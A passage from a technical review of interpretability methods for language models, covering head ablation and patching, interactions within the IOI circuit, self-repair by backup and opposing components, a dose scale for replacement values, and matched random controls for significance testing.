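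Treating a whole circuit as one unit doesn't solve the problem either. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the heads of GPT-2 small in groups, on prompts with unrelated names.

| Heads ablated | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 26 circuit heads | 4.75 |
| The 118 other heads | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

Ablating every head did less damage than ablating the circuit alone on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. The contribution of the other heads depends on the state of the circuit. They raise the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact and lower it by 1.08 when it is ablated.

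Vaidyanathan and colleagues propose keeping the interaction as a diagnostic. A large value indicates that a component's importance depends on context, but its sign doesn't show how components are related. The heads that detect repetition and the Negative Name Mover heads, which favour the wrong name, all have positive interactions with the rest of the model. But all 36 pairings of an S-Inhibition head with an early head have negative cross-interactions, while all 8 pairings with a Negative Name Mover head have positive ones. The early heads supply information that the S-Inhibition heads use. The Negative Name Mover heads do about half as much harm once S-Inhibition head 8.6 is ablated, and AND and OR gates don't describe this second relationship well.

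The toy models that researchers use as benchmarks may not show such effects. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found essentially no interaction in 99 of 129 transformers compiled from short programs. A discovery method could score well on these models and still fail on a trained one.

### Contrast and level

Necessity and sufficiency tests can disagree even when the contributions of components add linearly. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, considers a model that chooses between two answers by the sign of a sum s. Patching a component from one input into another changes s by the component's contrast, which is the difference between its contributions on the two inputs. Ablating the component's weights removes its level, which is its whole contribution on the current input. A component can have a large level and a small contrast, or a small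 level and a large contrast.

Suppose two components each contribute −0.5 on one input and 1 on another, so s is −1 on the first input and 2 on the second. Patching one component from the second input into the first gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which changes the answer. Ablating one component on the first input gives −0.5, which doesn't. So each component is sufficient to change the answer, but neither is necessary for the original one. A component can also be necessary but not sufficient, because patching doesn't change whatever the component contributes equally on both inputs.

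Khemais presents this as a difference between intervening on activations and editing weights. But he also proves that editing one component's output weights has exactly the same effect as removing the same directions from its activation during a run. The disagreement therefore comes from the replacement value. The component from earlier outputs 4 on the clean prompt and 2 on the corrupted one. Counterfactual ablation removes its contrast, which is 2, and zero ablation removes its level, which is 4.

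Khemais tested the theory on small transformers that look up the value paired with a key. A marker in the input determines whether the network should use the displayed key as it is or first undo a fixed substitution. In one network, patching the first MLP block changed the answer on 85% of 20 test pairs, but the network still answered 57% of inputs correctly after he ablated that block's weights. This fits the theory, but the test is weak because the theory allows the two results to differ by any amount.

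In another network, ablating one head made the network wrongly apply the reverse substitution to 93% of the ordinary keys, while it still answered 96% of the substituted keys correctly. When Khemais also ablated an MLP block, the network answered 99.7% of the ordinary keys correctly but treated 97.7% of the substituted keys as ordinary. The head was necessary for ordinary keys only while the MLP block was intact. Purely additive components can produce such a reversal, but in a real network, removing a head also changes what the later MLP blocks compute.

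To see how much this matters, Khemais predicted the effect of each ablation on the assumption that the other components' outputs stay fixed. He then measured the prediction's largest error in logits and the share of inputs on which it gave the right answer. In the first 14 ablations, the largest error was below 6.78 when the predictions were accurate and above 9.95 when they were inaccurate. He applied this rule unchanged to all 39 possible ablations in the five networks. It failed on nine of them, and seven had errors between 6.78 and 9.95, a range in which none of the first 14 had fallen.

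The rank correlation between the size of the error and the share of right answers held up, at −0.83. On a second task, with one newly trained network, it was −0.90. A strong correlation is not surprising, because both measures describe the error of the same prediction, one in logits and the other in answers. The failure of the cutoff is more informative, because it shows that the same error in logits can change many answers or few, presumably depending on how close the network already was to changing its answer.

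### Necessity on a particular input

Most of the results so far are averages over prompts. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues argue in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) that such averages cannot establish necessity. They rely on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy of three kinds of claim. An associational claim is about what occurs together, such as an activation and a refusal. An interventional claim is about what happens when someone changes the activation. A counterfactual claim is about what would have happened in one particular case if the activation had been different.

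Activation patching usually shows that the average output changes:

E[M(X; do(a := v))] ≠ E[M(X)].

Necessity, in Joshi and colleagues' sense, concerns a single input x₀:

M(x₀; do(a := 0)) ≠ M(x₀).

Neither statement implies the other. If ablating a head raises the logit difference by 3 on half the prompts and lowers it by 3 on the rest, the average effect is zero, even though the head matters on every prompt. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found this kind of variation in GPT-2 small, where the standard deviation of the denoising effect across prompts was larger than the average effect for 22 of the 26 heads in the IOI circuit.

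Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without further assumptions. In Pearl's procedure, one infers the hidden factors behind the observed case, changes the variable of interest, and recomputes the outcome with the hidden factors held fixed. This is difficult for a medical patient because nobody can both give and withhold a treatment under identical conditions. But a language model's forward pass has no such hidden factors, apart from small numerical differences between runs, so a researcher can run the same prompt with and without the ablation and compare the outputs. The researcher can therefore measure necessity on one input for a specified component and replacement value. One open question that Joshi and colleagues list is when activation patching in transformers amounts to a counterfactual.

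Their argument is stronger for broader claims. The meaning of "without this head" depends on the replacement value and on whether the other components respond or stay fixed. Each choice defines a different counterfactual. A claim about a concept such as honesty also requires an account of which activations represent it, which the model's code doesn't provide. Finding one set of components that produces a behaviour also doesn't rule out other sets that produce it.

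In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. The count depends on how they interpreted verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some authors use loosely.

### How much both tests can settle

Joshi and colleagues read Heimersheim and Nanda as advising researchers to use both noising and denoising, and call this a practical step towards closing the gap between evidence and claim. For two components, using both methods distinguishes AND, OR and additive combinations, which neither can do alone. If researchers report the effect on each prompt as well as the average, they can also see on which prompts the component was necessary.

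With three components, both tests can fail. Suppose A, B and C each output 1 when clean and 0 when corrupted, and the model produces the right answer if at least two of them are clean. (It can compute this as ReLU(t − 1) − ReLU(t − 2), where t is the sum of the three outputs.) Noising A changes nothing because B and C are still clean. Denoising A changes nothing either, because one clean component is not enough. The same holds for B and C. Each component's noising effect, denoising effect and interaction are therefore all zero, although the three components together completely determine the answer.

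Noising any two of them at once reveals their role, but a researcher has to know which combinations to try. According to Vaidyanathan and colleagues, only a full search over combinations is guaranteed to account for all interactions. The 26 heads of the IOI circuit alone have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues avoided a full search by ablating heads in groups that seemed to share a function, but this requires a good idea of what the heads do beforehand.

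## How far an ablation moves a signal, and how other components respond

When a researcher ablates an attention head, later components may compensate for part of the loss, which researchers call self-repair. The measured effect of the ablation then understates how much the head was contributing.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure self-repair by comparing an attention head's direct effect with the actual change in the correct token's logit when they ablate the head. The direct effect is the amount that the head's own output adds to that logit without passing through any later layer. If nothing else responds, ablating a head with a direct effect of 0.5 should lower the logit by about 0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, the rest of the model has restored 0.3.

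### Backup heads, the Hydra effect and opposing neurons

The backup heads that Wang and colleagues found on IOI are an early example of self-repair. *Conditional Co-Ablation* repeats the experiment by zeroing the three Name Mover heads and reports how much each group of heads contributes directly to the logit difference.

| Heads | Intact model | Name Movers ablated |
|---|---|---|
| 3 Name Movers | 2.52 | 0 |
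| 8 backup heads | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| 133 other heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
| Logit difference of the whole model | 2.57 | 2.29 |

MLP blocks also contribute, so the rows don't add up exactly. The ablated heads contributed 2.52 to the logit difference, but removing them lowers it by only 0.28. The backup heads make up about 1.1 of the gap. The 133 other heads make up slightly more, because their combined contribution changes from negative to positive. They include the Negative Name Mover heads, which push the output towards the wrong name, so part of the repair may come from heads that no longer lower the logit difference.

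*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reported similar compensation after ablating whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter model. A toy model in the paper shows why such results are hard to interpret. In it, x normally equals a signal u, and the output is y = x + f, where f comes from a later component. In one version, the later component erases the signal, so f = −x and y is always 0. In the other, it outputs 0 when x is intact and u when x is missing, so y is always u. Setting x to zero leaves y unchanged in both versions, although the later component acts as a backup only in the second.

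Rushing and Nanda studied single heads on ordinary text, whereas earlier work had looked at narrow tasks and whole layers. They resampled each head in Pythia-1B over a million tokens. Other parts of the model partly compensated for the loss of many heads, and they identified two mechanisms behind this. The amount of compensation varied widely from token to token, and on some tokens the model did better without the head.

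The first is the final normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a scale S that grows with the stream's length. If an ablation shortens the stream, the new scale S′ is smaller and every remaining contribution grows. For a head with no later layers to respond to it,

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, ablation removes the head's direct effect of 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than a third of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation restores around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat this figure as a rough guide. They examined one head in Pythia-160M on the tokens where its direct effect was largest. The scale shrank on 91% of these tokens with resampling, 99% with mean ablation and 100%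 with zero ablation.

The second mechanism involves neurons that oppose earlier components. Suppose a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron, responding to that head, subtracts 0.7x. Ablating the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. In Llama-7B, the neuron in the last MLP block that compensated most made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. The neurons that did this differed between prompts. Among the tokens where Pythia-160M's last MLP block compensated most, no neuron was one of the top ten compensating neurons on more than 16%.

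Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation. They also pointed out that self-repair makes importance hard to define, because if the model fully makes up for the loss of a head with a large direct effect, the head could be called either irrelevant or important but replaceable. They were less worried about how self-repair affects finding circuits, because repair is usually incomplete and a few components matter far more than the rest.

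### Measuring a head before and after the main heads fail

*Conditional Co-Ablation* searches for backup heads by ablating each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a chosen primary set, here the Name Movers. A head's score is how much its effect grows when the primary set is removed. The effect is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, weighted by the clean probabilities.

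A small example from the paper's proof shows why the second state is necessary. Let q be 1 while the primary heads work and 0 after their removal, let b be the activation of a backup, which is normally 1, and let the answer's logit include the term

q + (1 − q)b.

While q is 1, changing b has no effect. An irrelevant head could have the same activation, zero gradient and zero effect, so measuring heads one at a time in the intact model cannot distinguish the backup from an irrelevant head. When q is 0, the term equals b and the backup carries the whole signal, so the two sources form an OR gate.

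On IOI, ranking heads by their effect in the intact model separated the eight documented backup heads from the others only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.603. Ranking them by their effect after the three Name Movers were removed gave 0.758, and ranking them by how much their effect grew gave 0.941. To test whether any severe disturbance would produce the same result, the experimenters also removed 16 other sets of three heads, matched to the Name Movers in depth, damage to the task and change in the output. The average AUROC for these sets was only 0.40.

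The experimenters also removed the Name Movers gradually. In the table, output size is relative to the intact model, and the effect is the further drop in logit difference from ablating one backup or random head.

| Name Movers | Output size, backups | Output size, random heads | Effect, backups | Effect, random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.046 | 0.017 |
| One removed | 1.031 | 1.001 | 0.059 | 0.010 |
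| Two removed | 1.082 | 1.004 | 0.083 | 0.010 |
| All three removed | 1.150 | 1.006 | 0.102 | 0.009 |
| All scaled down by 25% | 1.038 | 1.002 | 0.062 | −0.009 |
| All scaled down by 50% | 1.077 | 1.003 | 0.076 | −0.014 |
| All scaled down by 75% | 1.114 | 1.005 | 0.090 | −0.019 |

The backup heads respond almost exactly in proportion to the reduction in the Name Movers. Scaling the Name Movers down by a quarter produces about a quarter of the full response on both measures, while the random heads hardly change. The backup response therefore does not require the Name Movers to fail completely.

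The backup heads' response also affects the output. With the Name Movers ablated, fixing the backup heads at their outputs from the intact model lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. The backup heads kept 81% of their growth when the normalisation scale was fixed, so normalisation doesn't explain the pattern. The evidence beyond this circuit is weaker. Growth correlated positively with measured repair in 11 of 12 tests on four kinds of head, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

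### The dose of a replacement value

One way to vary the strength of an ablation is to scale down a head's output. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) put every replacement value on a common scale so that researchers can compare how far different ablations move the same signal.

Take one activation, such as the output of a single neuron, on a clean prompt and on its partner. Let m be the midpoint of the two values and D the contrast, which is the partner value minus the clean value. Replacing the activation with v gives the dose

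λ = 2(m − v)/D.

The dose λ is +1 at the clean value, 0 at the midpoint and −1 at the partner value. A dose of +1 means no intervention, despite the name. The signal moves a distance of (1 − λ)/2 times the contrast.

Suppose the clean value is 2 and the partner value is 1, so m is 1.5 and D is −1. Zero ablation has a dose of 2 × 1.5/(−1) = −3, so it moves the activation twice as far as swapping in the partner value would. If the mean over the reference prompts is 1.4, mean ablation has a dose of −0.2, which is close to neutral.

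On another pair of prompts, the same neuron outputs 1.55 and 1.45. The midpoint is still 1.5, but D is now −0.1, so the same mean gives 2 × 0.1/(−0.1) = −2. The activation moves by 0.15 instead of 0.6, but it moves much further relative to the difference between the neuron's outputs on the two prompts.

Swapping the roles of the two prompts reverses the sign of D. In the first pair, the clean value becomes 1, the partner value becomes 2, and zero ablation has a dose of +3. The ablation moves the activation away from the partner value, so it exaggerates the signal it was intended to remove. Because any constant gives the two prompts of a pair opposite doses, the average dose can be neutral even when no single run has a neutral dose.

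| Ablation | Dose |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual | −1 |
| Zero | 2m/D, which is neutral only if the midpoint is 0 |
| Mean, with reference average ā | 2(m − ā)/D |
| Resample, from the same task | Near +1 or −1, depending on the donor's class |
| Resample, from ordinary text with average b | 2(m − b)/D on average |

For mean ablation, if every pair had the same two values and a fraction q of the reference prompts had the same answer as the clean prompt, the mean would be m + (½ − q)D and the dose would be 2q − 1. A balanced reference set gives a dose of 0. A set with three quarters of its prompts in one class gives +0.5 if the clean prompt is in that class and −0.5 if it is in the other.

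With resampling, the dose is random. If the donor values have mean μ and standard deviation σ, the dose has mean 2(m − μ)/D and standard deviation 2σ/|D|. Suppose the donors come from the task, half from each class, and all prompts in a class produce the same value. The replacement then equals either the clean or the partner value, so the dose is +1 or −1 with equal probability, which gives it mean 0 and variance 1.

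Real activations also vary within each class. If the within-class variance is s², the donor values have a total variance of D²/4 + s², and the variance of the dose is 1 + 4s²/D². Ahmad and colleagues measured dose variances of 1.35 to 2.48 for the main neurons in their experiments.

Rushing and Nanda drew donors from ordinary text. This can amount to zero ablation with some added noise, for the same reason that a mean over ordinary text can be close to zero.

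Ahmad and colleagues also measured the doses of mean ablation. In their main task, the dose for a single prompt pair reached 5.1 in absolute value. The median doses for heads 9.6 and 9.9, two Name Mover heads in GPT-2 small, were 0.03 and 0.00. But 40% of prompt pairs for head 9.6 had doses outside −1 to +1, compared with 8% for head 9.9. Mean ablation is thus much less uniform for head 9.6 than for head 9.9, although their median doses are almost the same.

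### Straight-line responses

Ahmad and colleagues developed the scale to study self-repair in four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models judged whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false counterpart that differed only in the asserted attribute. They measured the verdict margin, which is the average logit of the words for the correct verdict minus the average logit of the words for the wrong one.

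In each model, they found one or two MLP neurons, which they call the core, that strongly influence the verdict. Setting the core to its partner value lowered the total margin by 53% to 57%, and they conclude that the core carries more than half of the effect. But that share depends on the dose, because this swap both removes the signal and inserts its opposite. If the model responds linearly, removing the signal without inserting its opposite would lower the margin by only about a quarter.

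They then measured how much later units contribute while the core is at a given dose:

1. Run the prompt with the core at dose λ and record the verdict margin.
2. Run the partner prompt with its own core at dose λ and save the later unit's activation.
3. Repeat the first run with that saved activation in place of the unit's own, and record how far the margin falls.

A positive result means that the unit supports the correct verdict at that dose, and a negative one means that it opposes it. Both measurements of the margin use the same altered core, so damage that the core causes by other routes cancels out. Within the range from −1 to +1, Ahmad and colleagues found that a unit's contribution E is close to a straight line,

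E(λ) = own + γλ.

The term "own" is the unit's contribution at the neutral dose, and the slope γ is how much the contribution changes with the core. The paper calls a unit with a negative slope a counterweight and one with a positive slope a relay.

One neuron in Mistral-7B has an own term of −0.39 and a slope of −0.40. It lowers the correct verdict's margin by 0.79 in the clean state, by 0.39 at the neutral dose, and by about zero when the core is fully reversed. Neutralising the core therefore leaves the neuron opposing the correct verdict, but less strongly. A researcher who saw its contribution rise by 0.40 might report that it had compensated for the damage.

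The main test covered 81 units, mostly single neurons, in layers after the core. Ahmad and colleagues used the models' weights to select units whose outputs promote or suppress words for truth or falsity. Sixty-eight units (52 counterweights and 16 relays) had a slope reliably different from zero. Of the other 13, seven had slopes near zero and six narrowly missed the statistical threshold.

Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line to the responses at three doses (+1, 0 and −1), then measured the response at +½ and −½. The lines predicted these new points with a median error of 9% of the unit's range, and explained 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model. Each unit's fit uses the same slope for true and false statements but a separate own term for each, because the unit may also receive information about the verdict that bypasses the core. With a single own term, the predictions for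 Mistral were worse than using each unit's average.

Because the new doses lie between the fitted ones, they show that the response is smooth but not that it is straight. Interpolating between neighbouring measured points predicted the new values about four times as well as a single straight line did, judged by squared error relative to measurement noise. The curvature is therefore real, but it is small, because allowing for it changed the estimated slopes by less than their standard errors.

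The weights offer some independent support. For each unit, Ahmad and colleagues calculated how closely the vector the core writes to the residual stream aligns with the weights the unit uses to read from the stream. The rank correlation between this alignment and the size of the slope was 0.55 to 0.82 across the models. The alignment doesn't predict the slope's sign, and it correlates about as strongly with the unit's effect in the clean model.

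### Self-repair as the release of opposition

Ahmad and colleagues argue that these slopes explain self-repair, contrary to Rushing and Nanda's conclusion. A counterweight responds to the core in the same way before and after an ablation. Removing the core's signal removes what the counterweight was opposing, so the counterweight's contribution rises without any mechanism that detects damage. A steeper slope or a larger dose should then produce more apparent repair, and some of the variation that looks like noise under resampling would come from the dose varying at random.

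They tested this on indirect object identification (IOI), using a task, model and components that other researchers had chosen. The core consisted of Name Mover heads 9.6 and 9.9, and ten heads from the known circuit are in later layers.

| Head | Role | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | Negative Name Mover | −0.886 |
| 11.2 | Backup | −0.127 |
| 10.2 | Backup | −0.084 |
| 11.6 | Backup | −0.058 |
| 10.0 | Name Mover | −0.055 |
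| 11.9 | Backup | −0.018 |
| 10.10 | Backup | −0.018 |
| 11.10 | Negative Name Mover | Curved response |
| 10.6 | Backup | Not reliably different from zero |
| 10.1 | Backup | Not reliably different from zero |

Seven of the ten heads follow the straight-line law, and all seven are counterweights. The response of head 11.10 is curved, plausibly because this head receives much of the core's signal through head 10.7. When Ahmad and colleagues fixed head 10.7 together with the core, the response of head 11.10 became nearly straight and its slope almost quadrupled.

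"Opposition" describes head 10.7 well, since it lowers the logit of whichever name the model is about to predict. The word fits the backup heads less well, because they already support the correct name in the intact model, with a combined direct contribution of 0.57. Their negative slopes mean that they support it less while the Name Movers are active. Rushing and Nanda had explained such heads differently, suggesting that several heads can perform the same task and a later one does so if no earlier one has. As evidence, they showed that the backup heads began to copy names when given the residual stream that the Name Movers normally read.

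The straight line fits both accounts. In the OR-gate example, the backup contributes (1 − q)b, which is zero in the intact model, where q = 1, and rises in a straight line as q falls to 0. A negative slope therefore shows that the component responds to small changes in the signal, but not that it was opposing the answer before the ablation.

The results for head 10.6 are harder to reconcile with a single law. *Conditional Co-Ablation* uses this head as its example of a dormant backup, because its direct contribution tripled from 0.07 to 0.21 after all three Name Movers were removed. Ahmad and colleagues found almost no slope for it, but they left the third Name Mover free, moved the other two by a controlled dose, and measured the head's total effect rather than its direct contribution. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement.

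### How much of the repair is release

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured how much of the repair comes from known opposing heads. They used zero ablation to remove heads that help retrieve the correct name on IOI, and divided the repair exactly into three parts:

- weaker suppression by copy-suppression heads, which lower the logit of a name that the model is about to repeat;
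- changes in the direct contributions of all other remaining heads and MLP blocks;
- the change in the final normalisation.

With ten heads ablated in GPT-2 XL, the repair was 0.97 logits. Of this, 0.32 came from copy-suppression heads suppressing less, 0.51 from other components, and 0.14 from normalisation. The copy-suppression heads lowered the logit difference by only 0.41 in the intact model, so they could not have contributed more than that by ceasing to suppress. When Gupta and colleagues ablated 20 or more heads, the other components contributed at least twice as much as the reduced suppression. Some of those components may be counterweights in Ahmad and colleagues' sense, but reduced suppression by the identified heads explains only about a third of the repair in this model.

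The proportions change with model size. Gupta and colleagues removed similar amounts of direct contribution from Pythia models, then held the responding heads at their clean outputs at the answer position to measure how much those heads mattered. The table gives the loss in logit difference.

| Model | Direct contribution removed | Loss with normal responses | Loss with backup heads fixed | Loss with backup and suppressing heads fixed |
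|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

Pythia-410M, the smallest model, does slightly better after the ablation than before, and most of its repair disappears only when the suppressing heads can't respond. In Pythia-12B, the largest, holding the backup heads fixed adds 0.30 to the loss, and also holding the suppressing heads fixed adds another 0.14. Pythia-12B also repairs less overall. Its suppressing heads lower the logit difference by 0.2 in the intact model, compared with 1.1 in Pythia-410M, so there is less suppression to remove. Ablating heads with the same direct contribution would therefore make them look unimportant in Pythia-410M and important in Pythia-12B.

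Another experiment counts against the simplest account of the backup heads, that they respond directly to the loss of the retrieval heads' output. Gupta and colleagues removed that output only from what selected later heads receive, while all other components still received it. A direct response should have raised the backups' contributions, as full ablation did, but they hardly changed or fell slightly. The backups may instead respond to changes in other components. This limits what direct alignment between weights can explain, but it doesn't contradict the straight-line law, which describes a total response by any route.

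The effect of normalisation also depends on the type of intervention. Ahmad and colleagues found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response of three example neurons, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate of roughly 30%. These results need not conflict, because deleting a component tends to shorten the residual stream vector, while a swap inserts another signal of similar or greater size. For deletions, Ahmad and colleagues recommend keeping the normalisation scale fixed as a control.

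### Large doses and components that switch on

Ahmad and colleagues' main study used one task and read the verdict at one token position, so it doesn't show how components respond when a model writes a longer answer. The 81 units were selected by the words they promote or suppress, which probably favours units that act directly on the verdict, and the ratio of counterweights to relays may be quite different elsewhere. The separate test on IOI helps, but it covers only ten heads in a small model. Some of those results depend heavily on the clean run. Without it, two of the later heads no longer had reliable slopes, while one head that the intervention could not reach appeared to have a reliable one.

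A more serious limit is that responses usually level off when the dose is outside the range from −1 to +1. Only ten of the 68 units stayed on their lines beyond a full reversal. Many ordinary ablations fall outside this range, including zero ablation in the worked example and mean ablation of head 9.6 on 40% of prompt pairs. For these, the slope may still predict which components will appear to compensate, but the law gives no reliable estimate of how much.

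The slope for one pair of components also depends on whether other components are ablated. In models with two core neurons, applying small doses to both at once moved the later units by more than the sum of the separate responses. A researcher who leaves one of several redundant sources intact will therefore measure too small a response.

Ahmad and colleagues also accept that some components may switch on only after damage. Such a component would have no slope near the clean state and would activate once the core signal fell below some threshold. The way they selected units gives no reason to expect that they would have found one. The proportional response of the backup heads in *Conditional Co-Ablation* makes a single sharp threshold unlikely for that group, but both papers average over many prompts. If a component switched on at a different dose on each prompt, the average could still rise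 smoothly. To tell a gradual response from a switch, a researcher would have to apply a series of small doses to individual prompts and plot each response separately.

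## Comparing an ablation with random ablations of matched size

Self-repair can make an important component look unimportant, but researchers can also overestimate a component's importance, because ablating almost any part of a model does some harm. Some components contribute to nearly every task, so removing them damages whichever task the researcher measures. Spoofing can do harm even if the component had no part in the task. Ablation also reduces the network's capacity, which Li and Subramani allow for in their comparison across tasks.

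Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, show that a raw drop in accuracy can be misleading. They studied Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model with 24 layers. Six use ordinary attention, and the other 18 use linear attention, a substitute that needs less computation. They removed a layer by passing its input on unchanged. Removing the six ordinary-attention layers lowered average accuracy on five benchmarks from 0.476 to 0.210, but removing six random layers lowered it to 0.206. The first drop alone is therefore not strong evidence that the model depends on ordinary attention in particular. Removing the 18 linear-attention layers gave 0.202, compared with 0.199 for 18 random layers. Scores this low are close to what guessing would give, so accuracy had little room left to show a difference.

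Researchers use matched random controls to estimate how much of a drop is general damage. They apply the same ablation to randomly chosen components that match the tested ones in stated properties, such as number and layer. The random directions in amnesic probing served the same purpose.

### From a comparison to a p-value

The harm from a random ablation varies from one set of components to the next, so a researcher needs many control sets. A full test has five steps:

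1. Split the prompts into two halves. Use the first half to choose the candidate set S, for example the five heads whose ablation does the most harm.
2. Ablate S on the second half and record the harm, D(S).
3. Draw B random sets of the same size, R₁ to R_B. Ablate each on the same prompts and by the same method, and record D(R₁) to D(R_B).
4. Subtract the average harm of the control sets from D(S). The difference estimates the harm beyond that of a typical set.
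5. Count the control sets that do at least as much harm as S. If there are k of them, the p-value is (k + 1)/(B + 1).

Testing the candidate heads on the same prompts used to choose them would give them an unfair advantage. Suppose all 144 heads of GPT-2 small matter equally and their measured effects differ only because of noise. On the prompts used to choose them, ablating the five heads with the largest measured effects would still have a larger measured effect than ablating almost any random set of five. This advantage would disappear on new prompts, where the noise is different.

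If the candidates are no different from a random set, S and the control sets are B + 1 draws from the same pool, and S is equally likely to have any rank among them. The chance that S ranks in the top k + 1 is then (k + 1)/(B + 1), which is the formula for the p-value.

Even if ablating S does more harm than ablating any of the control sets, the p-value cannot be lower than 1/(B + 1). With 20 draws this minimum is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. A researcher who tests several candidate sets needs more draws, because correcting for multiple tests raises the smallest p-value. The Holm correction, a standard way to limit the chance of any false positive, multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on.

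| Random sets drawn | Lowest possible p-value | Lowest possible after correcting for 12 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.167 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.048 | 0.571 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.119 |
| 250 | 0.004 | 0.048 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.012 |

### Choosing what to match

A random control rules out only explanations that apply equally to the control sets. Each row in the table below adds a condition to the rows above it.

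| Property that the control sets share with the candidates | Explanation that the control rules out |
|---|---|
| Number of components | Removing this many components usually does this much harm |
| Number in each layer | The candidates are in layers where any removal is harmful |
| Component type | The candidates are a larger or more disruptive kind of component |
| Activity or attention pattern | Any component that is this active, or attends to the same tokens, would have the same effect |

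Matching by layer matters because a change in an early layer reaches everything after it, and matching by type matters because components differ greatly in size. In GPT-2 small, an MLP block has 24 times as many weights as an attention head, so ablating random heads would be a very lenient control for ablating a few MLP blocks.

Stricter matching leaves fewer components to draw controls from, and matching can be too strict. If several heads do the same job and a researcher matches on every visible sign of that job, the control sets will contain the other heads that do it. Ablating the candidates may then do no more harm than ablating the controls, even though the model relies on both.

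### Five heads for copying in GPT-2 small

Huang applied the whole procedure to GPT-2 small in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, which also measured the effect of zeroing heads after the output projection. In the main task, each prompt contains four common words, a full stop and the first three words again, and the model should copy the fourth. Huang selected heads on 100 of these prompts and tested them on another 100.

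The misplaced zeroing came from existing code that Huang was auditing. That code attached its hook, a function that intercepts activations during a run, to the output of the whole attention layer, where the heads are already mixed. A random control would probably not have revealed the mistake, because the same code would have damaged the control sets in the same way. Huang instead wrote tests to check that the corrected hook zeroes only the requested head's numbers and that removing it restores the original output. The mistake mattered just as much in DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of the model, where the effects measured with the misplaced and corrected hooks had a correlation of 0.001 and their top five heads again did not overlap.

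Huang also had to choose a metric that could measure the damage. GPT-2 small copied the right word on 99.5% of prompts but scored 0% on a second task, adding two numbers between 1 and 20. An ablation cannot lower the addition score, and it lowers copying accuracy only if another word overtakes the right one. The log-probability of the correct answer can fall on both tasks even when accuracy does not change. It averaged −0.83 nats for copying and −7.44 nats for addition, where a nat is the unit of a natural logarithm. Huang therefore ranked the heads by how much ablating them lowered this log-probability.

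Three of the five selected heads are in the first layer, one is in the second and one is in the last. On the test prompts, ablating one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 nats on average, which reduces its probability by about a third.

| Heads ablated | Average harm (nats) | Middle 90% of control sets |
|---|---|---|
| The five selected heads | 0.412 | |
| Five random heads | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 |
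| Random heads from the same layers | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 |

None of the 1,000 sets in either control reached 0.412, so both p-values were 0.001. The second control is useful because four of the five heads are in the first two layers, and ablating any heads there might do as much harm. Ablating other heads in the same layers did only an eighth as much. Huang kept the candidates out of the layer-matched sets, but about one in six of the sets drawn from all 144 heads should contain at least one candidate.

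This test is easier to pass than it may appear. Huang ablated each head alone and averaged the effects, rather than ablating five heads together. The selected heads had the five largest effects on the first half of the prompts, and the ranking of all 144 heads was almost the same on the second half (a rank correlation of 0.974), so the top five are almost certain to have a larger average effect than five random heads. The result rules out noise and average damage as explanations, but it doesn't show how much harm ablating all five heads together would do.

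It also doesn't show that the heads matter for copying in particular. To test this, Huang subtracted each head's effect on addition from its effect on copying. Ablating the selected heads also lowered the log-probability of the correct sums, by about 0.27 nats, which left a difference of 0.139 nats. The average difference for random heads was 0.011, but 77 of the 1,000 random sets matched or exceeded 0.139, giving a p-value of 0.078. Huang then ran the experiment once more with 500 prompts per task, having committed in advance to report the result. Ablating the selected heads again harmed copying far more than either control did, but the difference between the tasks shrank to 0.056 nats and its p-value rose to 0.274.

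In DistilGPT2 the difference was 0.492 nats, with a p-value of 0.001. The selected heads may be more specialised in that model. However, addition is a poor task for this comparison because neither model can add. When a model gives the right answer a very low probability, a small change in its log-probability may have nothing to do with arithmetic.

### Masking and steering vision heads

To find the heads in a vision-language model that carry information from the image, researchers often rank heads by how much they attend to the image region that a question is about. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, made 12 such rankings for Qwen3-VL-8B, varying the wording of the question, the source of the images and the tokens whose attention they measured. They took the top 100 heads from each ranking, about 9% of the model's heads, and tested each set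 in two ways.

The first test, masking, stops the heads from attending to the image. This ablation is narrow because the heads can still attend to the text. The score is the drop in the probability of the correct answer to a question about a photo, minus the drop when the photo shows none of the possible answers.

The second test, steering, makes the heads attend to one photo in a grid of four. The score is the probability of the correct answer when the heads attend to the right photo, minus its probability when they attend to a wrong one. Kadir and Sonntag compared each set of heads with 20 random sets that matched its number of heads in each layer.

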